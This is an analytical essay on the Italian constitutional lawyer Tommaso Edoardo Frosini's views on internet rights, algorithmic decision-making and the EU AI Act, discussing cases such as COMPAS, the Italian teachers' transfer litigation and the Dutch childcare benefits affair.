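# Tommaso Edoardo Frosini on artificial intelligence and the constitution

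## Who Frosini is and how he finds new rights in existing constitutions

Tommaso Edoardo Frosini (born 1964) is an Italian constitutional lawyer and professor of comparative public law at Suor Orsola Benincasa University in Naples. He writes about what constitutions can offer people who live much of their lives through computers, the internet and, lately, artificial intelligence. He is a liberal in the European sense, in that he distrusts the state wherever individuals could act for themselves. He thinks technology has on balance made people freer, and that the constitutions of liberal democracies already contain most of the rights a digital society needs.

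According to Frosini's *Curriculum vitae*, he took a law degree at La Sapienza in Rome in 1989 and a doctorate in the theory of the state in 1995, taught at Sassari and at LUISS in Rome, and moved to Naples in 2007. He has defended the Italian Senate before the Constitutional Court several times, and in 2013 he sat on the committee that drafted the final report on constitutional reform for the prime minister's office. His early books deal with popular sovereignty, voting and forms of government. Technology became a main subject only later, though he published an article on a bill to protect computer data in 1992.

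The writings on technology overlap a good deal, and Frosini often carries whole pages from one into the next. The main ones are these:

- Frosini (2014), in *Liberté, egalité, internet*, a journal editorial, attacks governments that censor the web, with Turkey's ban on Twitter and YouTube as the chief example. A book with nearly the same title followed in 2015 and reached its third edition in 2023. Raffiotta (2016), in a review of *Liberté Egalité Internet*, takes the title as a motto with which Frosini celebrates the internet.
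- Frosini, in *Il Costituzionalismo nella Società tecnologica* (2020), gives the fullest account of the new rights. The short book *Apocalittici o integrati* (2021) covers much the same ground.
- Frosini (2022), in *L'orizzonte giuridico dell'intelligenza artificiale*, turns to AI and to the European Union's plan to regulate it.
- Frosini (2023), in *L'ordine giuridico del digitale*, joins the two. Its list of rights comes from the 2020 article and its section on AI repeats the 2022 one almost word for word.
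- Frosini (2024), in *Le criticità della legislazione e qualche rimedio*, deals with the defects of legislation and some remedies for them.

Constitutionalism is the doctrine that law must limit power so that individuals stay free. A constitution is a text, and Frosini points out that some constitutions contradict the doctrine. He compares constitutionalism to a plebiscite that people renew every day, because it keeps developing new ways to protect freedom. "Technological constitutionalism", a label he credits to the constitutional lawyer Pasquale Costanzo, is the same doctrine rethought for a society that technology has reshaped.

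Other scholars usually use "digital constitutionalism" in a more demanding sense. They want constitutional limits on private platforms as well as on states, and they look to the EU to set them. Lamberti, in *Costituzionalismo digitale, poteri delle piattaforme, intelligenza artificiale e democrazia*, traces the development from the EU Court of Justice's judgments of 2014 and 2015 to later EU legislation. Pollicino (2025) asks whether the EU's AI regulation meets the standards of European constitutionalism. Frosini cites some of the same judgments but has much less faith in the legislation.

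### The debt to Vittorio Frosini

Much of the vocabulary comes from the legal philosopher Vittorio Frosini, whose *Cibernetica diritto e società* ("Cybernetics, law and society") appeared in 1968. Tommaso Edoardo Frosini calls it the first book on the subject in Italy and one of the first in Europe, and he rather sharply criticizes colleagues who think they discovered the topic.

The first chapter of that book is about "artificial law". Vittorio Frosini contrasted it with natural law, using the Greek distinction between *physis* (nature) and *techne* (what people make). In his account, a machine that reasoned about law would use rationality alone, without passions. He called this a model and even a myth, one that attracts technologically advanced societies and worries lawyers with a humanist education. He advised taking up the new possibilities anyway, because he thought technological thinking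 was becoming a second nature for humanity. Tommaso Frosini's optimism about AI builds on this view.

Vittorio Frosini introduced "computer freedom" (*libertà informatica*) in a 1981 essay on protecting privacy in a computerised society. It covers control over the data that others hold about oneself and the use of computers to give and obtain information. Tommaso Frosini thinks the internet has shifted the emphasis towards active use, from a freedom *from* to a freedom *to*. A person with a connection can publish without an editor or a licence, and can search for what others have published. He finds both activities covered by Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information through any medium and across frontiers. He regards this 1948 wording as perfect for the internet.

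### Reread or rewrite

Frosini's central question is whether technology creates new freedoms that need new constitutional provisions, or whether lawyers can interpret the existing provisions to cover them. He cautiously chooses interpretation, saying that applying the old freedoms to computing is not yet entirely out of date. He would reread freedom of information, communication, association, assembly and private enterprise, along with political freedoms, in light of the technology people now use to exercise them. In 2023 he further justified this approach by arguing that without it the digital world might become a "constitution-free zone".

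On this view, some claims have a "constitutional tone". No text names them, but social and technical change has tied them so closely to a protected freedom that the constitution already implies them, and the interpreter's task is to make them explicit. Frosini calls the method "technologically oriented interpretation". The interpreter finds the old freedom that a new technology affects, asks what a person now needs to exercise it, and reads that need into the text.

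Others preferred to set out internet rights in new texts. In November 2010 the jurist Stefano Rodotà proposed an Article 21-bis for the Italian constitution that would have given everyone an equal right of access to the internet, but Parliament never adopted it. Brazil passed a law on internet rights, the Marco Civil, in 2014, and a commission of the Italian Chamber of Deputies later drew up a 14-point Declaration of Internet Rights. Frosini doubts that the Italian declaration has any legal force. He also thinks it unnecessary, since the rights in such documents are already in the constitution and the European treaties, or an interpreter can derive them from those texts.

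Frosini says that computer freedom is "undoubtedly" a new form of freedom, and he describes his project as putting new wine into new skins. New wine in old skins would describe his method better, since he finds these rights in existing constitutions. Read charitably, he means that the content of the rights is new while their legal source is old, and I think this fits most of what he says. But the method leaves a lot to the interpreter, usually a judge, who has to decide which new needs count. The term "constitutional tone" names the result of that decision but doesn't provide a test for making it.

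At one point, Frosini extends his rereading beyond freedoms to the separation of powers. He argues that rulers used to control citizens by controlling information and that the internet has made this harder, so the freedom to seek and spread information amounts to a new form of the separation of powers. The constitutional lawyer Alessandro Pace criticised the tone and terms of an earlier version of this argument in his 2006 commentary on Article 21 of the Italian constitution, which covers free expression. Frosini acknowledges the criticism in a footnote as courteous but clear-cut, then repeats the passage without answering it. The argument is hard to defend as it stands, because the separation of powers divides public authority among bodies that can block one another, and a well-informed citizen cannot block anything. Frosini is describing something closer to publicity, which may well restrain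 governments but is a different safeguard.

### Internet access

Frosini has argued for a constitutional right of internet access since a round table in Rome in November 2010. The argument in Frosini's 2020 article goes roughly like this:

1. The First Amendment to the US Constitution and Article 11 of the French Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789 protect the communication of ideas, and courts can read both to cover communication online.
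2. Once internet use is general, nobody can fully exercise that freedom without a connection. Freedom of expression therefore presupposes the freedom to get online.
3. People also need the internet to deal with public offices, and so to exercise most of their rights as citizens.
4. The state must therefore remove the obstacles that keep people offline, through investment, education and public spending.

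The resulting right has two sides. One is access to content, which is part of free expression. The other is a social right, a claim on the state for a service, equal in standing to the rights to schooling, health care and social security.

Frosini relies on two decisions for authority, but neither goes as far as he does. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the US Supreme Court struck down parts of a 1996 statute that made it a crime to send "indecent" or "patently offensive" material to minors online. It held that the First Amendment fully protects speech on the internet, unlike broadcasting, which gets weaker protection. The ruling protects internet speech from government censorship, but it does not recognise a right to a connection, which no party had asked for.

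The French decision is much closer to Frosini's method. In decision 2009-580 DC of June 2009, the Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court, reviewed a law that let an administrative authority cut off subscribers' connections over copyright infringement. It held that Article 11 implies the freedom to access online services, given how widespread they had become and how much they mattered for democratic life. An administrative body could therefore not have the power to cut people off. The court was applying technologically oriented interpretation to a 220-year-old text, almost exactly as Frosini describes it. But this decision too only protects people who already have a connection. The Conseil did not order the state to connect anyone, and Parliament responded within months by giving judges the power to suspend connections.

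So the case law supports access to content but not the social right, for which Frosini cites his own book. The second paragraph of Article 3 of the Italian constitution would have been a better source. It obliges the Republic to remove economic and social obstacles to equality, and Frosini's language about removing obstacles, the full development of the person and the participation of all workers comes from it. An Italian lawyer could base the social right on that paragraph, but the argument would be specific to Italian law and would not follow from free expression alone.

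Vint Cerf, one of the engineers who designed the internet's basic protocols, argued in the *New York Times* in January 2012 that internet access is a means to rights and not itself a right. People once needed a horse to make a living, he wrote, but what mattered was the right to make a living, not a right to a horse. Frosini partly concedes this, since he too calls access "instrumental" to other rights. But he replies that access has become indispensable to exercising a freedom online, so whoever takes away access also takes away the freedom. In *Diritto a Internet o diritto alla libertà di manifestazione del pensiero?*, the constitutional lawyer Annamaria Poggi (2019) takes a position between the two, arguing that the internet has renewed an old right rather than created a new one.

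Cerf's point seems to me weaker against the social right than it looks. Education is also largely a means to other things, and constitutions still protect it. But he is correct that a right derived in this way depends on the technology. If people stopped communicating through the internet, the argument for access to it would no longer hold. Frosini could accept that without giving up much of his position.

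It is less clear what the social right would require in practice. Frosini cites European Commission figures from 2022 that put Italy 18th in the EU for connectivity, with 46% of the population lacking basic digital skills. A law providing free public wi-fi, the one new internet law he said in 2020 he would welcome, would do little for those people. Teaching them would cost much more, and interpreters cannot derive a budget for it from a clause on free speech.

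### The right to be forgotten

The second example starts from privacy. In 1890 the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis defended a "right to be let alone", with intrusive newspapers in mind. Frosini argues that databases changed the problem, because what now matters is who collects and combines a person's data. Privacy therefore grew from protection from intrusion into a power to control one's own data, which is the other half of computer freedom. The web changed the problem again, because a newspaper story that used to fade within a day or so can now be found by anyone years later, whether or not it still describes the person.

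From this he derives a right to have information erased when it is no longer part of a person's present identity, and a right to have old information put in context, since "a truth that is not updated is not a truth". He bases both on human dignity, which Article 1 of the German constitution declares inviolable. In his view, all rights tied to the development of the person derive from dignity, and permanently defining someone by a past episode treats that person as an object.

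The leading case is *Google Spain* (2014). A Spanish man objected that a search for his name still led to newspaper notices from 1998 about the auction of his property for social security debts. The EU's Court of Justice held that a search engine must, on request, remove links to information that is no longer relevant from the results for a person's name, unless the public has a stronger interest in finding it. This applies even if the original publication was lawful, and the page itself can stay online. The Court relied on the EU's data protection directive and on the rights to private life and data protection in Articles 7 and 8 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. It did not rely on dignity, which is Article 1 of the Charter. Frosini also cites the *Schrems* judgment of 2015 as confirmation, but that case concerned transfers of personal data to the United States, not erasure.

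The EU then wrote the right into Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its 2016 law on personal data. People can demand erasure when, for instance, they have withdrawn consent or the data are no longer needed, with exceptions including freedom of expression and information. Frosini welcomes this move from judge-made law to legislation, though his approval is slightly at odds with his view that interpretation is enough.

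In *Google v. CNIL* (2019), the French data protection authority wanted Google to remove links from every version of its search engine worldwide. The Court held that EU law requires removal only from the versions for the member states, and measures that seriously discourage users in the EU from reaching the links through other versions. Frosini calls this a step back for the right to be forgotten and a step forward for Google. He leaves out that the Court also allowed national authorities to order worldwide removal after weighing the interests involved, so the ruling weakened the right less than he suggests.

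The judgment also poses a problem for the appeal to dignity. Frosini calls dignity "non-negotiable", but the Court said that data protection is not an absolute right and that other countries may balance privacy and access to information differently. If the right to be forgotten were simply a matter of dignity, it would be strange for it to be weaker abroad. Dignity explains reasonably well why a person has some claim against a permanent record, but it does not settle how far that claim reaches, especially when someone else is exercising the freedom to seek and receive information, which Frosini defends just as warmly.

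Frosini is aware that the list could keep growing. He suggests that the right to be forgotten has a counterpart, a right to be remembered, and he asks who inherits a dead person's emails, photographs and accounts. He tentatively proposes a mandate that leaves passwords and instructions to a trusted person. He classes this, too, as a development of computer freedom.

### No right specific to AI

Access, online expression, control of personal data and the right to be forgotten all came with computers and the internet. In a 2022 article, Frosini calls AI the new frontier of rights and repeats the passage on constitutional tone, but he names no right specific to AI in either that article or the 2023 one. The closest he comes is Article 22 of the GDPR, which limits decisions made solely by automated processing, but this is ordinary EU legislation from 2016, and he doubts that the GDPR as a whole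 suits AI. He also quotes with approval the constitutional lawyer Antonio D'Aloia, who says that the AI revolution, like the industrial revolution before it, needs a constitutional response in the form of new thinking about rights and principles, but Frosini has not yet tried to supply that response himself.

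## Decisions made by algorithms and the protection of personal data

Frosini addresses the main constitutional worry about AI, which is that public bodies and companies will use software to make decisions about people and that some of those decisions will be unjust. He takes this worry from two colleagues and accepts it, but argues that existing law can deal with it.

### The unconstitutional algorithm

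The constitutional lawyer Andrea Simoncini (2019), in *L'algoritmo incostituzionale*, discusses software that learns from records of past cases to predict how people will behave. If the records reflect unjust treatment, so will the predictions, and an official who follows them turns an existing injustice into the standard for new decisions. Simoncini compares this with the error David Hume found in theories of natural law, which derived what ought to be from what is. He calls such an algorithm "structurally unconstitutional", even if its code is published or a human makes the final decision.

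Frosini's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its formula was a trade secret, but in *State v. Loomis* (2016) the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consult its score at sentencing as long as the score was not the only reason for the sentence. Two months earlier, the news organisation ProPublica had published a comparison of the program's predictions for about 10,000 defendants in one Florida county with their records over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled 45% of the Black defendants and roughly a quarter of the white defendants high-risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had labelled 28% of the Black defendants and 48% of the white defendants low-risk.

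Bad data are only part of the problem. The company that sold COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. In 2016 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that an imperfect score cannot have both the same meaning and the same error rates for groups that reoffend at different rates. Correcting the records may narrow the gap, but someone still has to make the legal and political choice of which kind of equality matters.

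Simoncini proposes a principle of constitutional precaution, adapted from environmental law, under which uncertainty about a technology's harms does not justify leaving it unregulated. He wants binding rules that rank above ordinary legislation and apply while engineers are still designing a system, because waiting until the system is in wide use is usually too late. He also wants engineers to be taught constitutional principles during their training. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Simoncini cites as a critic, objects to strong versions of precaution because doing without a technology also carries risks. Frosini could have made the same objection, since he stresses what AI can do for medical diagnosis, but he accepts the principle.

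The second colleague is the constitutional lawyer Beniamino Caravita, who insists in *Social Network*, a book on social media, political consent and AI, that nobody should be able to hide behind an algorithm's supposedly scientific character. People must be able to access and understand the algorithm, and a judge must be able to review which data it used and how its makers framed the problem. The standard is the equal dignity of every person, which he finds in Article 3 of the Italian constitution and Article 1 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Caravita imagines a self-driving car that hits someone in a wheelchair and turns out to have been trained on images that contained no wheelchairs. A court that could not examine the training data would miss the central issue. He doesn't accept trade secrecy as an objection, since industrial law has always balanced it against other interests.

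### "All true, all correct"

After summarising both arguments, Frosini comments "Tutto vero, tutto giusto" ("all true, all correct"). He then gives several reasons for thinking that the danger is smaller than it sounds:

1. Lawyers who worry about unconstitutional algorithms are looking at a global question through national spectacles. Countries with deep-rooted constitutionalism and secure protection of dignity already use AI.
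2. Liberal democracies have constitutional procedures that work like "antibodies" against any violation. If they can deal with laws that destroy liberty, they can deal with a law that fails to make an algorithm knowable.
3. The Italian Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, has already held that judges can review algorithms.
4. Article 22 of the GDPR acts as a brake on algorithms taking over human choices.
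5. Legislatures can regulate algorithms if people fear them, as in France and New York City.

He therefore finds "algocracy" and "dictatorship of the algorithm" catchy but exaggerated.

The first reason proves little, since the United States has deep-rooted constitutionalism and still uses COMPAS. The last reason is odd coming from an opponent of detailed legislation, and one of its two examples, New York's Local Law 49 of 2018, is weak because it only set up a task force to study the subject. The other, France's 2016 law, does require public bodies to tell people when an algorithm contributed to a decision about them and to explain its main rules on request. Courts have since tested the remaining reasons, which are the antibodies, the Council of State and Article 22.

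### The teachers' cases

Italy's education ministry used software to carry out the huge national recruitment plan that came with the 2015 school reform. According to Nicotra and Varone (2019), the first dispute was mainly about how the ministry's algorithm assigned posts to the new teachers. Secondary school teachers complained that it had sent them to distant provinces, or to kinds of school they had not chosen, while lower-ranked colleagues got better posts, and nobody could tell them why.

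They lost before the regional administrative tribunal in Rome, but in April 2019 the Council of State decided in their favour (judgment 2270). The court approved of automating large, standardised tasks and treated the algorithm as an administrative act in digital form, with the usual legal consequences. The public must be able to find out who wrote it, how it sets priorities and which data it uses. The judge must be able to check everything from its construction to the entry, validity and handling of the data. The procedure was unlawful because nobody could work out how the program had allocated the posts.

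The second group of cases concerned transfers for the school year 2016–17. In the Consiglio di Stato's *sentenza 8472/2019* (2019), the judges described an algorithm that the teachers did not know and that had not worked correctly. The Rome tribunal had by then become hostile to the whole practice. In 2018 it held that software, even perfect software, can never replace an inquiry by a human official, and in T.A.R. Lazio's *sentenza del 27.5.2019, n. 6606* (2019) it added that a decision without reasons undermines the right to a defence in court, under Article 24 of the constitution. The Council of State disagreed with the blanket objection. In judgments 8472 to 8474, of December 2019, it allowed algorithms even for decisions that involve discretion, on three conditions:

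- **Knowability.** People must be able to learn that an algorithm is in use and understand its logic. A company that supplies software for public decisions cannot plead secrecy.
- **Non-exclusivity.** A human official must be able to check the result and confirm or reject it.
- **Non-discrimination.** The public body must correct the data and methods that produce discriminatory results.

The ministry lost again because it still could not show how its program had worked. In *I principi della legalità algoritmica*, Enrico Carloni treats the three conditions as the start of a second phase in the case law, after a first phase in which judges mostly asked whether algorithms were admissible.

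Frosini is right that these judgments subject algorithms to full review, but they give weak support for playing down Simoncini's concerns. The second and third conditions, as summarised in AteneoWeb's *Algoritmi in ambito amministrativo*, match passages of Simoncini's article, published earlier the same year, almost word for word. Judgment 2270 also requires public bodies to weigh the interests at stake in advance and to keep testing and updating their software, which is a partly precautionary approach.

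The ministry's programs applied fixed rules to scores and preferences, so they fit Frosini's description of an algorithm as a rule that people construct. Many newer systems derive their criteria from data, and Simoncini points out that even their programmers may be unable to say what those criteria are. A judge can demand the rule behind a transfer, but a neural network may not contain one in a form the judge could read.

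The Italian courts were also slow to agree with one another. Alfonso Celotto notes that two lines of litigation over the right to know an algorithm ended in opposite results, and concludes that the subject needs uniform rules. The delay had more practical consequences for the teachers. In December 2023, the law journal La Nuova Procedura Civile (2023) published a ruling that upheld one teacher's claim over the 2016–17 transfers, some seven years after the move.

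### When the antibodies come late

The Dutch childcare benefits affair is a much harder case for Frosini. For more than a decade, until 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered many of them to repay their entire childcare allowance, sometimes over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. From 2013 it used a self-learning program to choose which applications to check, and one of the program's risk indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The officials who received the high-risk files got no explanation of why the program had picked those files.

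The Netherlands has everything that Frosini lists: a liberal constitution, secure protection of dignity, independent courts and the GDPR. Yet its highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing repayment rule until October 2019. The Dutch data protection authority found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory in 2020. The government resigned in January 2021, by which time families had lost homes and savings.

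Frosini could reply that the harshest part of the affair was the repayment rule, which human officials and judges applied, while the program mainly determined who would face it. He could add that the Dutch constitution forbids courts to strike down statutes as unconstitutional, so one of the safeguards he relies on was missing. Both points are fair, but neither is enough to defend his argument. Dutch judges could have softened the rule by interpreting it differently, as they eventually did. More importantly, parents could not challenge a selection they did not know had taken place. Review after the event therefore depends on a duty to disclose the use of the algorithm before any harm occurs.

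### Article 22 as a brake

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Simoncini thinks these exceptions are so wide that it is hard to see when the rule would apply at all.

He also doubts the word "solely". Once an organisation introduces an automatic recommendation, officials tend over time to follow it, because doing so saves effort and makes the result look scientific. If they depart from it, they risk being blamed, like a doctor who overrules a diagnostic machine and turns out to be wrong. A person who complains then has to prove that the official simply approved the output, and the official can always claim to have agreed with it independently.

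Later case law gives Frosini more support on this point. *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, concerned a German woman who was refused a loan after a credit agency gave her a poor score. The agency argued that only the bank had made a decision. The EU Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency and the bank could each blame the other, and neither would owe the applicant anything. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they don't invoke it. That answers much of Simoncini's objection, though someone must still show how heavily the bank relied on the score.

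*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not meet this requirement, but it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must show the material to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the interests case by case. In 2019 Simoncini had doubted that anyone could enforce a right to an explanation, because the GDPR mentions one only in its preamble.

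Both rulings use the kind of technologically oriented interpretation that Frosini recommends, but the judges applied it to a detailed EU regulation rather than an old constitutional freedom. This legal restraint on algorithmic decisions works better than his critics expected, but the EU legislature had to enact it first.

### Design rules and a right to human interaction

Other Italian scholars want protection that starts earlier. In *Costituzione e intelligenza artificiale*, Casonato (2019) derives several new rights from the principles of the Italian constitution, including the right to know the reasons behind an AI's decision and whether one is dealing with a person or a machine. Frosini uses a similar method but leaves out these AI-specific rights. Simoncini (2023) has since argued for a constitutional right to comprehensible technological language, based partly on Article 24.

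Toscano (2025), in *Oltre il risk based approach*, goes further and objects to regulating AI by level of risk, as the EU does, because that makes fundamental rights negotiable in a calculation of convenience. Toscano would instead require designers to build dignity and substantive equality into their systems, and would give everyone a fundamental right to human interaction, which is meant to be more than human supervision of the machine.

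The Dutch case suggests that the design duty would do more good than the right to human interaction. Parents dealt with human officials, but those officials did not know why the program had flagged a file and had little freedom to depart from the repayment rule. A ban on using nationality as a risk indicator, enforced before the program went into service, would have prevented the discrimination that the data protection authority later found. But before engineers can build in equality, somebody must decide which errors should be equal and for whom, as COMPAS showed.

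### Frosini's case against the GDPR

Frosini relies on Article 22 but thinks the GDPR as a whole is poorly suited to AI. He lists even Article 22 among the problems, because the GDPR limits solely automated decisions without expressly banning automated ones, while producing such decisions is much of the point of AI. This criticism is less clear than his others, since it is hard to tell whether he finds the rule too weak or too strict.

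Article 1 of the GDPR protects individuals with regard to their personal data and also promotes the free movement of those data. Frosini sees a contradiction between an inalienable personal right over data and a right to circulate those data. The conflict is milder than he suggests. "Free movement" here mainly means that a member state may not stop data from crossing its border on privacy grounds, since the same protection applies in other member states.

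The GDPR leaves a gap because it does not cover data that do not identify anyone, which AI systems use in large amounts. Caravita argues that a purely individual idea of privacy no longer protects people enough, because companies often care less about who a user is than about what type of user they are. The GDPR applies again once a company uses a model built on such data to score an identifiable person, but by then the model has already sorted people into groups.

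The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for its purpose. Frosini says that this is difficult to achieve in AI, where the rule is "garbage in, garbage out". Simoncini uses the same phrase to explain how algorithms come to discriminate. If poor data is that hard to avoid, the sensible response is surely to check data more carefully. Frosini does not say what he would put in place of the accuracy rule.

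Frosini agrees with the private law scholar Giusella Finocchiaro that the GDPR's reliance on consent to specific uses does not suit AI, because developers reuse data for purposes that nobody foresaw. Simoncini is just as scathing about consent and calls its freedom a fiction, because people who refuse must give up the service. But consent is only one of six legal grounds for processing data under the GDPR. Another is the company's "legitimate interests", and in December 2024 the EU's data protection authorities accepted that this ground can in principle cover the training of AI models. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing this into the GDPR. Frosini's criticism is therefore right about consent but less so about the regulation, which had more room for AI than he allowed.

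Compliance favours big technology companies, which can afford the lawyers and paperwork, over small European firms, which struggle. Frosini quotes Thomas Ramge and Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, who think Europeans are helping the digital giants without noticing. There is decent evidence for this. The economist Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that just after the GDPR took effect, websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% and concentration among those suppliers rose by 17%, with Google gaining market share. This is Frosini's strongest criticism, though it supports lighter duties on small firms more than weaker rights.

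In 2023 Frosini added that the law should protect privacy only where it matters. People put much of their data online themselves, so control should focus on the most sensitive kinds. That would save effort, but ordinary data can reveal sensitive facts. He himself cites research in which 68 Facebook likes were enough to predict a user's sexual orientation with 88% accuracy.

### An algorithm that guards privacy

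Frosini ends his 2022 article with what he calls a provocation. He suggests that AI could regulate privacy, rather than being regulated by privacy law. An algorithm would look for sensitive data, such as facts about health, sex life, religion or politics, being processed without the consent of the person concerned. It would either block the processing or trigger a penalty afterwards.

The idea is attractive because data protection authorities are small and the amount of processing is enormous. Companies already run software that searches their own files for personal data. Turning such a tool into an enforcer is another matter, because it would need to know a great deal:

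- **Whether the data are sensitive.** In 2022 the EU Court of Justice held that even a partner's name can count as sensitive, since it may reveal a person's sexual orientation.
- **Whether the processing is unlawful.** Missing consent does not settle this. The GDPR allows the use of sensitive data on other grounds as well, among them medical care, public health and legal claims. A hospital that treats an unconscious patient has no consent, and blocking its access to the patient's records could kill someone.
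- **What everyone else is processing.** To find violations, the system would have to inspect the very data that it exists to protect. Whoever ran it would have a view of the whole population's illnesses and beliefs, which is a strange thing for a liberal to want.

Even a very accurate system would make many mistakes. Suppose that one processing operation in 1,000 is unlawful, and that the algorithm blocks 99% of the unlawful operations and 1% of the lawful ones. Out of 100,000 operations, 100 would be unlawful, and the algorithm would block 99 of them. It would also block 999 of the 99,900 lawful ones, so about ten out of every eleven blocked operations would be lawful.

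Those numbers would be tolerable if the algorithm only passed suspicious cases to a human investigator, but not if it imposed penalties automatically. An Italian authority could not impose automatic penalties in any case, because the Council of State's three conditions require that an official can overrule the system, that the accused companies can understand its logic, and that a court can review both. Frosini does not say who would do the checking. The data protection authorities are the natural candidates, but they would then have to supervise an AI system as well as the companies.

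## The European Union's AI regulation

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed a regulation that sorted AI systems by how much harm they could do. It banned a few uses, put strict duties on "high-risk" uses such as software that screens job applicants, required some other systems to disclose that they were AI, and left the rest alone. Frosini attacked the proposal in his 2022 article and repeated most of his criticisms in 2023. The EU adopted the law, now known as the AI Act, in 2024 and amended it in 2026.

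### The objections

Frosini's main objection is that detailed rules about technology soon go out of date. He wants lawmakers to set principles and leave the details open. His example of rapid change was the metaverse, the shared virtual reality that Facebook had just announced. Public interest in it soon faded, and chatbots upset the proposal instead. In a way this supports his argument, since he also failed to predict which technology would matter.

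He also thinks that length makes a law unusable. He counts 89 recitals (the numbered explanations that open an EU law), 85 articles and nine annexes, and calls the result a thicket in which even a trained lawyer gets lost. Those totals are right, but he wrongly adds that Article 4 alone has 44 paragraphs. The 44 items were definitions in Article 3. Article 4 was a single sentence that let the Commission update the law's list of AI techniques as technology changed, which is the kind of flexibility he wanted. Frosini repeated the mistake in 2023, when he also listed the text among the regulations the EU had already passed, although it was still being negotiated.

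Frosini wants the law to encourage AI before it punishes misuse. He calls for "promotional rules" and says the first aim should be to avoid inhibiting research, especially in medicine. His description of the balance is fair, since only three of the proposal's 85 articles dealt with support for innovation, while the fines went up to €30 million or 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. Two of the three articles concerned regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised, time-limited settings for testing an innovation. Frosini defines a sandbox as a setting where the authorities relax the ordinary rules. The proposal relaxed them less than this suggests, because it kept participants liable for any harm and mainly made it easier for them to reuse personal data.

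Frosini wants AI law to be "stable but not still", a phrase he adapts from the American jurist Roscoe Pound. His model is Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which provided for a review every six months. He thought the EU proposal relied on sandboxes for its own revision, and remarked that this didn't seem equivalent to Canada's reviews. He was right that the two differ, but the proposal also had a separate review clause, Article 84. It required the Commission to reconsider the list of high-risk uses every year, and the whole regulation three years after it began to apply, then every four years.

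This was slower than Canada's timetable, but the Canadian directive is a set of instructions from a cabinet committee to federal departments. It does not bind private companies, and the committee can change it without asking Parliament. Even so, a six-month review interval proved too short, and in April 2023 the government switched to a review every two years.

Frosini's last objection is that exceptions give officials too much freedom. He accepts the ban on subliminal manipulation, but says the proposal prohibited social scoring by public authorities "only in principle". Article 5, which contained the bans, did not include those words. It prohibited authorities from scoring people's trustworthiness if the score led to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment that was unjustified or disproportionate. An official could still argue about what counts as disproportionate, so the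 worry has some basis, but the ban was much firmer than Frosini reported.

Frosini has a better case on facial recognition and other biometric identification. The proposal banned police from using it live in public places, except where strictly necessary for certain purposes. He mentions the search for victims and the prevention of a "specific danger", a phrase he says could mean a great deal. The actual wording was narrower and required a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or of a terrorist attack. Frosini leaves out the widest exception, which allowed police to use the technology to find suspects in 32 categories of crime, from terrorism to fraud, if the maximum sentence was at least three years. A court or an independent authority normally had to approve each use in advance, but the rules still left a lot of room for the discretion that he fears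 could turn into arbitrary power.

### Minimal law and the charge of statism

Frosini takes his general view of legislation from Bruno Leoni (1913–1967), a legal philosopher at the University of Pavia and one of Italy's leading classical liberals. In *Freedom and the Law* (1961), Leoni argued that legislation lets a majority impose its will on everyone else, whereas Roman jurists and English judges had built up law gradually from disputes between individuals. Frosini calls this the doctrine of "minimal law" and summarizes it as the view that too much legislation can destroy liberty and hinders free enterprise. The English abstract of the 2022 article recommends minimal legislation for digital matters (mistakenly written as "animal legislation").

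Frosini sees support for AI and its benefits as a renewed liberalism that puts the freedom to make progress first. He accuses those who demand pervasive and detailed regulation of a new form of statism, by which states try to establish sovereignty over the digital world. He knew that few of his colleagues agreed. He ends the 2023 article by remarking that his views perhaps force him to sit on the side of dissent, but all the other seats are taken. The joke adapts a line that Italians usually attribute to Bertolt Brecht.

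Leoni is an awkward source for Frosini to rely on, though. He thought that law was certain only if people could rely on it for years, and he distrusted written statutes partly because a legislature could replace them at any moment. He would have objected strongly to a statute that came up for revision every six months. Promotional rules don't fit well with minimal law either. The Italian philosopher Norberto Bobbio, who analysed such rules in 1969, associated them with the welfare state, which uses subsidies and other incentives to steer people's behaviour. Frosini also cites with approval the national AI strategies of more than 30 countries, and these are a form of government planning. A liberal can reasonably want the state to help an industry and otherwise leave it alone, but Leoni wanted the state to do less than that.

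Patroni Griffi (2026), a constitutional lawyer at the University of Naples Federico II, more or less accepts the description that Frosini meant as a criticism. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* openly supports EU digital sovereignty and treats the AI Act as an application of constitutional principles. On this view, constitutions exist to limit private as well as public power, and if public law retreats, a few companies will exercise sovereignty instead, without being accountable to anyone. Matching duties to risk is a version of the constitutional test of proportionality. Responsibility stays with people and institutions, because handing a decision to an algorithm is itself a human choice.

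Frosini would find this hard to reject in principle, since his own definition of constitutionalism does not exempt companies. But his practical objections still apply, because a law with constitutional aims can be badly drafted. Patroni Griffi concedes that the Act could be simplified, and that without technical standards, audits and active authorities it could remain an elaborate text with little effect.

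### Too detailed and too vague

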